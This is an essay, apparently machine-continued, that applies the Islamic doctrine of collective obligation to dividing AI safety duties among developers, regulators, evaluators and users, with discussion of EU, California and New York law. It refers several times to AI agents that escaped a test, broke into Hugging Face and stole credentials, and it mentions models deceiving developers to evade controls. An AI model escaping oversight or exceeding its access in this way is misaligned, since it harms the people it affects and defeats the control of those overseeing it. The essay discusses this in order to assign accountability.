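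The jurists also held that a town must bury the dead whether or not the ruler has appointed an undertaker. A late or narrow AI law therefore affects who should act first, but it does not allow people who could prevent serious harm to wait.

### The inspector and the volunteer

Jurists also worked out how officials and ordinary people share the task of oversight, mainly in discussing the duty to command right and forbid wrong. The main study of this duty is Michael Cook's *Commanding Right and Forbidding Wrong in Islamic Thought* (2000). A central text is a saying of the Prophet that whoever sees a wrong should correct it with the hand, or failing that with the tongue, or failing that in the heart. Cook describes a popular division of labour based on this saying, in which the hand belongs to rulers, the tongue to scholars and the heart to ordinary people. Al-Ghazali gave ordinary people a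 larger role, since he thought a private person could rebuke a drinker or pour away the wine without asking the ruler first.

The duty applied only to people who knew that the act was wrong, and they could not spy on others to discover wrongdoing. Many jurists excused those who would put themselves in serious danger or had no prospect of success.

The market inspector (*muhtasib*) did similar work, known in Arabic as *hisba*, as an official, checking weights and measures and looking for adulterated food. In *The Ordinances of Government*, al-Mawardi compared the inspector with a volunteer who forbids wrong. The volunteer's duty is collective, but appointment makes the inspector's duty individual. The inspector therefore may not leave the work to do something else, as a volunteer may. The inspector must also answer complaints and look for visible wrongs, and may hire assistants, impose minor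 punishments and draw a salary.

An AI regulator is in the inspector's position. Once a government has appointed officials to check AI models, those officials cannot leave the work to academics and journalists, however good they are. Everyone else still has the volunteer's duty, which is met if the officials do their work properly.

Inspectors could not normally pry into private houses. Al-Mawardi made an exception when a reliable person reported that someone was about to commit murder inside, because waiting for proof would allow irreversible harm. A regulator with a credible report of a secret and dangerous training run could use the same argument to justify entering a data centre.

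### Working outwards from the developer

The allocation below is inferred from the jurists' rules about ability, access and assignment. It starts with developers, who know most about their models and have begun the dangerous activity.

| Who | Duty | What triggers it | What discharges it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Test and contain their models, stop dangerous runs and disclose the results | Starting to train or test a model that may be dangerous | Adequate testing and control, renewed whenever the model changes |
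| Deployers | Check the model in the setting where they use it, and keep someone able to switch it off | Putting the model into a product or changing its purpose | Continued checks for as long as the product runs |
| Evaluators | Run tests that need rare skills, and state what they left out | Having access to a model with an untested danger | One sound result, which releases other evaluators from that test |
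| Regulators | Name who must act, verify the work and step in if nobody acts | Appointment to the office | Their own performance, which volunteers cannot replace |
| Users and voters | Report faults, support competent people and press officials to act | Noticing a fault or learning of official neglect | A report that reaches someone able to act, or action by the officials |

A developer may pay an outside evaluator to run a test, much as al-Jassas let a rich person too ill to fight pay for somebody else to go instead. But the developer can't hand over the duty of stopping a dangerous run, because only the people who control the computers can stop it.

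Evaluators have the skill to test AI models but often lack access to them. Those without access have a duty to request it and, if they don't get it, to say so publicly. An evaluator that has access and is the only one able to test for a particular danger is in the same position as the only qualified judge. The regulator could then require it to run the test, though someone would have to pay.

Regulators have to assign the work before they can verify it. If developers release more models than evaluators can examine, an official who only reads the evaluators' reports is neglecting the unexamined models. A regulator with the necessary powers could fund more evaluators or make developers wait to release models, just as a ruler short of soldiers would have raised more or shortened the campaign.

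Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest drug doses, and it suggests ten times the right dose for a child. A nurse notices and gives the correct dose. Over the next week another 39 nurses see the same fault, and each could assume that somebody else has reported it. Complaining to a colleague doesn't release anyone from the duty to report, because the colleague can't fix the assistant. A report releases the other nurses if the hospital's safety officer has received it and told the staff. The officer must then switch the assistant off and inform the developer. The developer has to find the cause and warn every other hospital that uses the model, and the regulator has to check that it did. If the developer ignores the officer's report, the hospital should go to the regulator.

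### Three laws and their gaps

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already divides some of this work. It calls developers "providers" and gives them the heaviest duties, but the law firm Cooley notes that it also covers deployers, importers and distributors. A deployer can acquire a provider's duties if it puts its own name on somebody else's system, substantially modifies it or uses it for a high-risk purpose, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The reasoning resembles the jurists' view that people can bind themselves to a task by starting it.

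A regulation amending the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the substance of the duties, including risk management and human oversight, has not changed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to give companies technical standards before they have to comply. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay has mostly given the EU more time.

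Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to disclose when people are dealing with AI, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also expanded the office's enforcement role. Systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material have been banned since 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS had announced.

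By the jurists' reasoning, a company that knows how its hiring software can fail should deal with the problem now, because applicants already need protection, even though the EU has postponed the penalty until December 2027.

The Act leaves a larger gap before release. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Companies that follow a voluntary code for the largest models are expected to assess risks during development. But the Act itself is poorly suited to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, even though the developer's duty under the rules of assignment is strictest before release.

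California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to covering that stage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who warn of dangers.

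However, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and harm on a catastrophic scale. A company could argue that agents that escape from a test and steal credentials fit none of these descriptions. For the jurists, knowing of the danger and being able to prevent it was enough to create the duty. By that standard, the people who saw the agents escape would have to warn those at risk before anybody was hurt.

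New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was set to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that legislators first passed would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. New York's officials will therefore learn of dangers sooner than California's, but without a clear power to keep a dangerous model off the market, they can forbid wrong only with the tongue and not with the hand. If forbidding wrong includes preventing it, the state still has to give somebody that power.

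### When there is no ruler

No treaty commits the leading AI countries to common limits on dangerous models. Al-Juwayni considered a more extreme lack of authority in *Ghiyath al-umam*, a book on government dedicated to the Seljuk vizier Nizam al-Mulk. He held that Muslims have a duty to establish a ruler when they can. According to Contending Modernities, he based this duty on revelation and the example of the Prophet's companions. He then asked what should happen if no caliph or sultan was available.

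Al-Juwayni answered that essential public work must continue. In a passage that al-Marakeby (2024) quotes in *Egypt is Empty of Rulers*, he says that the people themselves must hold Friday prayers, lead soldiers and carry out retaliation for murder and injury. In extracts that Martino Diez selected and translated for the journal Oasis, matters that belonged to the ruler pass to the religious scholars, and the public must follow their decisions. If the scholars cannot all meet, each district follows its own, beginning with the most learned. Equally learned scholars should choose one of their number, or draw lots if they quarrel. Diez follows the historian Sohaira Siddiqui in *Into the crisis of authority in contemporary Sunni Islam*, which presents this as a move from a theory centred on the ruler to one centred on the community.

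By al-Juwayni's reasoning, governments cannot justify waiting for a world regulator. Each can supervise the developers within its reach, and those with more expertise can help the rest. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something like this on 30 November 2026. He offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, and called for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

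The proposed compact has four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes. The Prime Minister's Office also promised that the institute would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

This is a sensible statement of purposes, but it assigns very little responsibility. The guardrail on independent checks would allow experts to examine a developer's work, but it doesn't specify which experts must do so or what happens if none do. Al-Juwayni's order of succession is more specific. If institutes in five countries could all examine a new model, they could assign it to the one with the most relevant expertise, or draw lots, and the other four would know whose report to expect.

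The guardrail on control requires something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders told Burnham that no known method ensures a model will consistently act as its developers intend. The jurists did not think people could have a duty to do the impossible. Governments can still have a duty to pursue research that might make control possible, and they can stop developers from building models that would be dangerous without it.

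Experts also have less power today than al-Juwayni would have given them. His scholars would become the rulers of their districts, while the institute can only advise and developers can refuse its help. Local action also cannot replace a common limit on dangerous models. Establishing an authority to set and enforce that limit is still a separate duty, at least for states with enough influence to bring others into negotiations.

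### When the inspector is unreliable

Developers could come to control the officials who are supposed to check them. They employ many of the people who understand the models, can offer regulators better-paid jobs, and decide what outsiders see. Medieval inspectors also depended on the people they inspected. Because an inspector could not master every craft, the twelfth-century jurist al-Shayzari advised him to appoint a trustworthy member of each trade who knew its methods of fraud. But a baker appointed to report on other bakers may prefer to protect them.

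Later jurists of the Maliki school extended al-Juwayni's argument from absent rulers to unjust ones. According to al-Marakeby, Ali al-Adawi (died 1775) held that a judge who was unjust or demanded a lot of money counted as absent, so people could take their cases to the community. In the nineteenth century Muhammad Illish, the Maliki mufti of Egypt, applied this to a divorced woman who had no relatives to act as her marriage guardian. A judge should have acted instead, but she had chosen an ordinary member of the community. Illish upheld the marriage on the grounds that the judges of his day were judges in name only.

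If a regulator approves models without examining them, its approval is similarly no sound reason to believe they are safe. The duty to check them returns to other evaluators, and journalists and courts may have to expose the regulator's failure. They can do this without rejecting the regulator's authority altogether. Illish and his colleagues remained loyal to the state and drew salaries from it, but refused to accept some of its officials' decisions.

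Illish also limited what the community could take over. When someone asked whether ordinary people could execute a sorcerer if no ruler would, he said only the ruler could. He seems to have feared revenge and bloodshed, and he noted that sorcery was hard to prove. A group that distrusts an AI regulator could therefore publish its own tests or bring a lawsuit, but it could not break into a company's computers to stop a training run.

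The authority of a bad official returned to the community, not to the person with most to gain from the decision. In Illish's case, the woman did not act as her own guardian, and a large number of Muslims attended the wedding. By the same reasoning, a developer that considered its regulator incompetent, or the regulator's fees excessive, would not gain the right to certify its own models. It would need another independent examiner whose work the public could inspect.

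### What users can reasonably owe

Dividing the duty could easily give users tasks they cannot perform. Most people can't read a technical safety report, let alone test a model for dangerous abilities, and they may have little choice about using AI if their employer or hospital has adopted it. The AI Act's definition of deployers excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which seems right.

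Al-Shatibi's duty to put forward competent people fits users better than a duty to supervise AI themselves, but what it requires of them depends on what they can do. A voter in a country with its own AI companies can help elect a government that will regulate those companies. A voter elsewhere has less direct influence, though their government can still support a treaty. Neither has to study every model. If they learn that nobody is checking the dangerous ones, they can press their representatives to appoint someone.

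Officials and companies have to make these small duties possible. SB 53, for example, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. A user with evidence of an incident can report it without knowing how the model works. Employees often have better evidence than users and more to lose, so a developer that punishes them for speaking up shares the blame for their silence. The jurists who excused people in serious danger would probably be quicker to excuse a junior engineer who kept quiet about a warning for fear of being sacked than a director who had heard the same warning.

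## Does a shared duty weaken individual accountability?

According to verse 6:164 of the Quran, no soul bears the burden of another. The second clause of the jurists' rule seems to contradict this. If a town leaves a dead man unburied, everyone who could have helped has sinned, so some appear to bear the burden of their neighbours' neglect. Critics of AI companies may have the opposite concern. A company that has skipped its tests could welcome the idea that safety is everybody's duty, because blame shared by millions of people may not trouble any of them.

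### Each person's own omission

The usual way to reconcile the verse with the rule is to say that nobody in the town carries anyone else's sin. Each resident had a duty to see that somebody buried the man, and each separately failed in it. This answer relies on the majority view that God's command addresses every accountable person. If only some members owed the duty, the rest would be carrying those members' sin.

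Al-Juwayni compared the members of a community to a debtor and a guarantor who both default. Suppose Zayd owes a hundred dinars and Amr has guaranteed the debt. The creditor may demand the whole sum from either man. Payment by either man frees both, but if neither pays, both are in default. Amr cannot complain that he is suffering for Zayd's failure, because he too had a duty to pay and did not.

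The comparison also deals with the worry that sharing a duty dilutes blame. The creditor can ask each man for the full hundred dinars, not just fifty. Similarly, a bystander who leaves a child to drown bears full blame, however many others were on the bank, unless the bystander had good grounds for believing that someone else was going in.

Unlike Amr, who agreed to guarantee the debt, nobody in the crowd agreed to take on a duty. This hardly mattered to the jurists, because in their view God imposes duties without asking for consent.

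The harder case is someone who was unable to do what was needed. If Amr has no money, Islamic law gives him time to pay and doesn't treat his failure as wrongdoing. Similarly, a man who watches the drowning from his sickbed is not at fault for failing to swim. But Miqdadi reports that, on the majority view, he must still urge others to act, so he should shout from the window. If he stays silent, he is at fault for not shouting, but if he shouts and nobody comes, he has done all he could. A neighbour who slept through the drowning is not at fault.

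"Everyone sins" must therefore refer only to people who failed to do something they could have done, and what they could have done differs from person to person. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters and has never heard that AI models need testing is like the sleeping neighbour.

AbuTaleb and colleagues quote two texts on accountability that fit this reading. One is the verse that every soul is held in pledge for what it has earned, which is close in meaning to 6:164. The other is a saying of the Prophet that each person is a shepherd and is responsible for a flock. A shepherd who loses a sheep to a wolf is responsible for guarding it poorly, but not for the attack itself. Similarly, what a person must answer for may include failing to stop somebody else. AbuTaleb and colleagues regard AI developers and executives as shepherds because their products can shape how billions of people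 think.

### Must people have agreed to neglect the duty?

In Ibn Juzayy's version of the second clause, people sin if they agree to abandon the duty, whereas in the more common version they sin whenever it goes undone.

If two AI companies make a secret pact to skip an expensive test, both are at fault on either version. But if ten companies each notice that nobody has run the test, and each quietly decides not to pay for it, they have agreed on nothing, so a literal reading of Ibn Juzayy would clear all ten. That would be a strange result, and the second clause would seldom apply, since people rarely make an explicit agreement to neglect something. The rich people in al-Juwayni's example had not agreed to let the starving man die, either.

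The common version is better, provided it excuses people who could not have known of the need. Ibn Juzayy's wording may just describe the clearest case. People who have agreed to abandon a duty know that it exists and that the others are not performing it, so none of them can claim to have made an honest mistake.

### Sin without a sentence

Zulfiqar found that jurists rarely specified any worldly penalty for neglecting a collective obligation. Al-Zarkashi is an exception, since he allows the authorities to force people to perform the duty. This remedy works only while the duty can still be performed. The authorities can force a reluctant judge to serve, for example, but cannot compel a rescue after a man has drowned.

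One likely reason the jurists don't mention penalties is that guilt would be hard to prove. To punish a town for an unburied body, a court would have to establish what each resident knew, believed about the others and was able to do. The jurists could leave that judgment to God, who already knows these things.

The lack of penalties is a serious weakness of fard kifaya as a model for AI. It identifies exactly who is at fault, but they face no penalty in this life unless the state imposes one. A separate branch of Islamic law does make people pay for harm they cause, as opposed to harm they merely fail to prevent.

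### Who pays for damage?

Liability for damage (*daman*) is a duty to compensate that doesn't depend on sin. AbuTaleb and colleagues note that a person may be liable without having sinned, may have sinned without being liable, or may have sinned and be liable. A guest who trips and breaks a vase is liable but has not sinned. An arsonist has sinned and is liable. A bystander who lets a stranger drown has sinned but in most schools owes no compensation, though Maliki jurists could hold a passer-by liable for a life or property he could have saved.

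The jurists distinguished two ways of causing harm. A direct causer (*mubashir*) does the damage by their own act and must pay even if the act was permissible. An indirect causer (*mutasabbib*) creates the conditions for the harm and must pay only if their conduct was impermissible and clearly connected to it. In the jurists' stock example, someone digs a well in a public road. If a traveller falls in at night, the digger pays, because nobody may dig a well there. If someone pushes the traveller in, that person pays instead. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that when both kinds of causer are involved, liability usually rests with the direct one unless the harm cannot rationally be traced to that person.

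Several people can also directly cause harm together. Ibn Qudama considered three men working a siege engine whose stone kills somebody by accident. Each man's relatives owe a third of the blood money. Although the relatives did not fire the stone, this does not break the rule that no one bears another's burden, because they take on a debt, while any sin remains with the person who committed it.

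AbuTaleb and colleagues prefer the physician as a precedent for AI. Islamic law held doctors liable for harm they should have foreseen, and a well-known saying of the Prophet makes anyone who practises medicine without being known for it liable for the results. A competent doctor who has the patient's permission and follows accepted practice is not liable merely because the patient dies. Under this model, AI developers would have to anticipate risks and install safeguards, and compensate victims when they failed to do so. The comparison works well for a company whose customers know what they are buying. It is weaker for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had never given the kind of consent a patient gives.

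AbuTaleb and colleagues insist that people should be accountable both before God and through enforceable liability in this life. They criticise laws that shield companies from this liability, such as Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online platforms from being held liable for most of what their users post. In their view, legal immunity does not make a company ethically innocent. A company that has paid its damages in full has settled with its victims, but the people who made the reckless decision that caused the harm still have to answer for it before God.

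### What the Academy decided, and what it left out

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is probably the most authoritative body to have ruled on AI in Islamic law. It is a council of jurists belonging to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim states. It met in Doha in May 2025, and its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. The purpose, funding and outcomes must be lawful. The technology must bring benefit and prevent harm, must not insult religions, must protect information and rights, and must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Its use must also be honest, documented and transparent.

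The resolution has no provision on who is liable or should pay when AI causes harm, and it does not name developers, deployers or users. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025) prints the same text, so the omission is not an error in one copy. The Academy did recommend studying whether the law could grant AI legal personality, which would have to be settled before a model could be made to pay for damage it causes.

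The six conditions could still affect liability indirectly, although the Academy does not draw this conclusion. An indirect causer is liable only for impermissible conduct. A developer that releases a model it knows to be a threat to public security breaks the fifth condition, so its conduct is impermissible and it could be held liable as an indirect causer.

The jurists at Doha said more in their papers than in their resolution. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 33 papers on AI that scholars from 20 countries presented at the session. The eight papers mainly about legal capacity all concluded that AI is not an accountable person, because it lacks reason, free will and moral awareness. The six mainly about responsibility agreed that people must not pass it on to a machine. For instance, when AI contributes to a wrong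 diagnosis or a botched operation, the doctor and the hospital are liable, but only if someone was negligent.

Muhammad Akram Laldin, a Malaysian specialist in Islamic finance, went furthest in the other direction. He set out three possibilities: AI has no legal capacity, it has a limited capacity to hold rights and obligations, or it might one day be able to act in law in certain settings. He also proposed that the creator, owner, user and developer of the algorithm share a layered responsibility for unintended harm caused by an AI model. Ashaari and colleagues compare this to strict liability, under which a party pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

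Ashaari and colleagues criticise most of the papers for not distinguishing a spam filter from a machine that can learn and decide for itself. The distinction matters for the law of causation because whoever sets up a spam filter can fairly be treated as the direct causer of what it does. It is much less obvious who was the direct causer when agents broke into Hugging Face, since they were pursuing a plan that no person had given them. Ashaari and colleagues suggest also looking at how much control each party had, what it could foresee and what it stood to gain. AbuTaleb and colleagues think the problem is smaller than it looks. They argue that a developer can build in limits and require human approval, so an AI model is not like a child or a dog whose behaviour surprises its keeper, and that the fault usually lies in somebody's decision to release a system before it was ready.

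Ashaari and colleagues point out that Islamic law recognises companies as legal persons, with people behind them who can represent them. A company can therefore owe compensation, even though only the people in it can sin.

### An accident at a swimming pool

None of these sources works through a full case with a developer, a deployer and a user, so the following example is invented and its results are inferences. A public swimming pool uses an AI agent to control its chlorine. A developer built the agent, a maintenance company installed it, and an attendant watches a screen and can stop the pump. One afternoon the agent adds far too much chlorine, and the swimmers need treatment that costs £90,000 in all. The agent cannot owe the swimmers anything, and who does owe them depends on what went wrong.

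| What went wrong | Who compensates the swimmers | Who may also have sinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attendant saw a clear warning and let the pump run | The attendant, as direct causer | The attendant |
| The maintenance company had switched off the alarm, so the screen looked normal | The maintenance company | Whoever switched off the alarm or knowingly allowed it |
| The developer knew of the fault and concealed it | The developer | The staff who concealed it |
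| The developer concealed the fault and the maintenance company switched off the alarm | Both companies | Staff at both companies |
| Nobody was careless | Probably nobody | Nobody |

The top row is harsh because a rule that favours making the direct causer liable would allow companies to put a low-paid employee at the end of a process they designed and then make that employee pay for the harm. The exception for harm that cannot rationally be traced to the direct causer helps the attendant if the screen showed nothing unusual. If it showed forty false alarms a day, the attendant arguably had a poor chance of recognising the real one, and the tests of control, foresight and profit all favour holding the companies liable. One of the Doha papers argued, in Ashaari and colleagues' summary, that those who control a technology and benefit from it must answer for the harm it does, a principle under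 which the attendant should rarely pay.

If both companies are at fault, each would pay £45,000 under Ibn Qudama's way of dividing the blood money. A court that instead considered control and foresight might make the developer pay more, because only the developer knew of the fault from the beginning.

In the last row, the swimmers bear the cost themselves because the companies are at most indirect causers and neither has done anything impermissible. Under Laldin's layered responsibility, the companies could still have to pay. That seems fairer to the swimmers, who gained nothing from having an AI agent in charge of the chlorine, but it would change the classical rule.

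Suppose the manager of another pool had seen the same fault a month earlier and told nobody, assuming that some other customer would report it. That manager did not cause the accident and in most schools owes the swimmers no compensation. But reporting the fault was a collective obligation, and the manager knew of the danger and could easily have reported it. The manager is therefore to blame for neglecting that obligation, and so is every other customer who kept quiet. Their blame does not reduce the compensation the developer owes.

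### Which duty comes first?

People who work on a shared danger may neglect duties of their own. Jurists considered a related question when they ranked individual and collective obligations, and most put individual obligations first. Miqdadi takes several examples from the Shafi'i school. A pilgrim making the obligatory circuits of the Kaaba should not break off to join a funeral prayer, since the circuits are the pilgrim's own duty and other people can pray over the dead. If a funeral and the Friday prayer coincide and time is short, the Friday prayer comes first.

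Miqdadi also attributes the opposite view to al-Juwayni, al-Juwayni's father and others, including al-Isnawi. They reasoned that performing an individual obligation saves only oneself from sin, while performing a collective one saves the whole community. Al-Zarkashi disputed that al-Juwayni had meant to rank the duties this way. Their argument supports only a weaker conclusion. A woman who buries a stranger may deserve more credit than one who says her noon prayer, because she has relieved a thousand neighbours of a duty, but it doesn't follow that she may skip her own noon prayer to do it.

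A third group held that each kind of duty is superior in some respects, and Miqdadi agrees. The main example in favour of collective obligation is that a swimmer should save a drowning man even if he misses the time for prayer. But the rescue may take priority for reasons that have little to do with the two categories. If the swimmer is the only person who can reach the man, the rescue has already become an individual obligation. He can also make up the prayer later, but by then the man would have drowned. Defence against invasion, another of Miqdadi's examples, also tends to become an individual obligation for those close enough to fight.

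AbuTaleb and colleagues write that communal obligations "generally outweigh individual ones" when resources are limited. Most jurists held the opposite, and the paper doesn't mention the dispute. It offers the rule to institutions choosing among beneficial uses of AI, such as a school that can afford either personalised tutoring or software for preserving Arabic. The rule does no harm there because neither purchase is anyone's individual obligation, but it could do a good deal of harm if applied more widely.

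Suppose a developer publishes excellent research on how to control AI models, which every other company can use, but doesn't test its own unreleased model. It might argue that the research's benefit to the public outweighs the missing test. On the majority's ranking this argument fails, because testing the model is the developer's own duty. The research also doesn't make the model safer until somebody applies it. The same goes for a researcher who leaves a dangerous experiment running unattended to finish a paper on AI safety.

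The rescue example suggests that safety work could excuse neglecting another duty only when the danger is serious and urgent, nobody else is dealing with it, and the person can make up the neglected duty afterwards. An engineer who misses a deadline because she is shutting down agents that have escaped from a test easily meets these conditions, but few people doing ordinary safety research would.

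### The employee who knows

Suppose another engineer finds out a week before a model's release that nobody at her company has tested whether it can escape. She cannot claim she thought someone else had done it. If she has the access and the skill, she should run the test, and if not, she should tell someone who can. If her managers listen, the duty is theirs. If they do nothing, she has to consider telling a regulator or an outside evaluator, and her duty to the public may then conflict with her promise to keep the company's secrets.

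Keeping that promise is an individual obligation, so under the majority's ranking she may not break it just because AI safety is important. She would need a justification something like the one for rescue, with a grave danger, little time and no permitted way to get help. Even then, she should disclose only what the other party needs. She could tell a regulator that the test is missing without handing over the model's design.

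In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute of roughly this kind. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), published on 2 October, reported that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts as of a week later.

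OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details of what the three had done.

The researchers rejected this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers urged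 OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

We cannot tell from these accounts who was right, and each side could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of whom they were talking to. The answer depends partly on what the material was, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and whether the researchers had tried other routes first. If Korbak's account is correct, he had no conflict of duties over METR, because his employer had assigned him to talk to it. If OpenAI's account is correct, the value of the researchers' safety work would not by itself excuse them. They would have to show that the danger could not wait and that they had no permitted way to raise it.

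The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety at OpenAI. If they are right, the effect on their former colleagues can be described in the jurists' terms. Before October, an employee who noticed a missing safeguard might reasonably have believed that one of these three would raise it. Now that the three are gone, the employee can't rely on that belief and would need another reason to keep quiet.

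## Can the duty bind people outside the Muslim community?

Most of the leading AI developers are secular companies in the United States and China, and few of the people who run them would accept that God has given them a duty to test their models. The jurists described collective obligations as duties of Muslims. If these obligations bind only Muslims, they don't apply to most of the people with access to the most dangerous models.

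Jurists never defined the boundaries of the community. Zulfiqar thinks this was probably deliberate, because the jurists were using these duties to work out who belonged to a moral community, and they put a person's identity as a Muslim above every other loyalty. That suggests the community consisted of believers, but it doesn't settle whether non-Muslims have the same duties.

If only Muslims owe the duty, applying it to AI has an awkward result. Suppose two engineers at the same company notice that nobody has tested whether a model can escape, and only one is Muslim. She must make sure that someone runs the test, while her colleague, who has the same access and skill, has no duty of this kind.

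### Do the detailed rules apply to unbelievers?

Muslim jurists agreed that God commands everyone to believe. They disagreed about whether unbelievers also have to pray, fast and follow the other detailed rules. *The Relevance of Islamic Law to Non-Muslims in Muslim Juridical Sources* argues that the question probably began with real cases in early Muslim societies, although later theorists discussed it so abstractly that some notable jurists thought it had no bearing on real life.

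Bhojani (2026) reports in *The Scope of the Imperative and non-Muslim Responsibility to Sharīʿa Duties* that the prevalent view in all the schools was that non-Muslims have Sharia duties before God. Its supporters included leading Shi'i theorists such as al-Sharif al-Murtada (died 1044). They could cite Quran 74:42–44, in which people in hell explain that they did not pray or feed the poor.

Opponents pointed out that an unbeliever's prayer is not valid, and that converts do not have to make up the prayers they missed, so a command to pray would achieve nothing. The majority replied that someone who hasn't washed still has a duty to pray and must wash first, just as an unbeliever must first believe. Some Hanafi jurists in Central Asia exempted unbelievers from acts of worship, but not from the law of contracts or most of the criminal law. Others thought that unbelievers had to obey the prohibitions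 but not the positive commands, since anyone can refrain from stealing but only a believer can pray.

The majority view among these jurists implies that staff at a secular company who knowingly leave a dangerous model untested have sinned, just as Muslims in their place would have. The verse about hell supports this better than the usual examples of prayer and fasting do, because it mentions feeding the hungry, which is on Wahb's list of collective obligations. But the majority were talking about judgment in the next life, so they could consistently hold this view without making non-Muslims perform the duties in this one.

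If only the prohibitions apply, the company may not release a model it knows is likely to kill people, but it has no duty to find out whether the model is likely to do so, which gives it a reason to stay ignorant. The Central Asian exemption is less of a problem than it looks, because a safety test isn't an act of worship. A jurist who accepted the exemption could still hold a non-Muslim developer liable for damage.

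Bhojani describes a more useful distinction. The Akhbaris, a Shi'i school that relied heavily on the reported sayings of the Prophet and the imams, rejected the prevalent view. In response, some modern theorists of the rival Usuli school separated moral responsibilities that apply to everyone from commands that apply only to believers. Rescue seems to be a universal responsibility, and the funeral prayer a command to believers. Testing an AI model that could kill people is much more like rescue than like the funeral prayer.

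Non-Muslims can also end the duty for Muslims without owing it themselves, as in the earlier example of the town council that fed migrant families. If a secular evaluator tests a model well, Muslim evaluators need not repeat the test. Who belongs to the community therefore matters mainly when nobody has acted.

### What Muslims could do by themselves

The most cautious use of fard kifaya would limit the duty to Muslims and ask what they can do about AI risk, which needs no new theology. An essay for the Yaqeen Institute argues that Muslims living under non-Muslim legal systems still have collective obligations. For example, where the state appoints no judges of Islamic law, community leaders must appoint the most qualified people they can find. The essay also reports that al-Juwayni ranked redress for the oppressed among the most important collective obligations. Muslim lawyers could fulfil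 part of that duty by helping people harmed by an AI model.

Muslim-majority states have few leading AI developers, but the Gulf states have gained influence over AI by investing in American ones. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, as one of four initial equity funders of Stargate, its new data-centre venture. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company called Humain. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

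An investor who cannot test a model is like al-Jassas's rich man who is too ill to fight and has to pay for someone else to go. A fund buying a $2 billion stake could insist that the company let outside evaluators examine its unreleased models, and could set aside another 1 per cent, or $20 million, to pay them. The $20 million would be half of what Open Philanthropy planned to give for technical safety research over five months in early 2025.

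In September 2024 ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World with Saudi Arabia's AI authority. To turn this charter of principles into a collective obligation, its supporters would have to agree on which tasks are necessary, who can do them and how everyone else will know they have been done. Al-Shatibi's advice on education suggests starting with training. If no ICESCO member state has people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, the states have to train some, and scholars could teach that this training is itself a duty.

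The main objection is that Muslims acting alone could fulfill all their duties and the danger might hardly change. They make up about a quarter of the world's population, and each is obliged to do only what they can. A minority shareholder cannot stop a training run, and a mosque in Jakarta cannot inspect a model in San Francisco. If a secular company skips a test and no Muslim could have known about it or prevented it, nobody has neglected a collective obligation.

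Investment could also increase the risk from AI, because governments that have put billions into it want a return and may press for speed over safety. Their influence also worries some developers. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the hope of further Gulf money could give those governments some soft power over the company. Investment terms that fund independent evaluators and give the investor itself no access would reduce the risk of such influence.

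### A duty that reason can find

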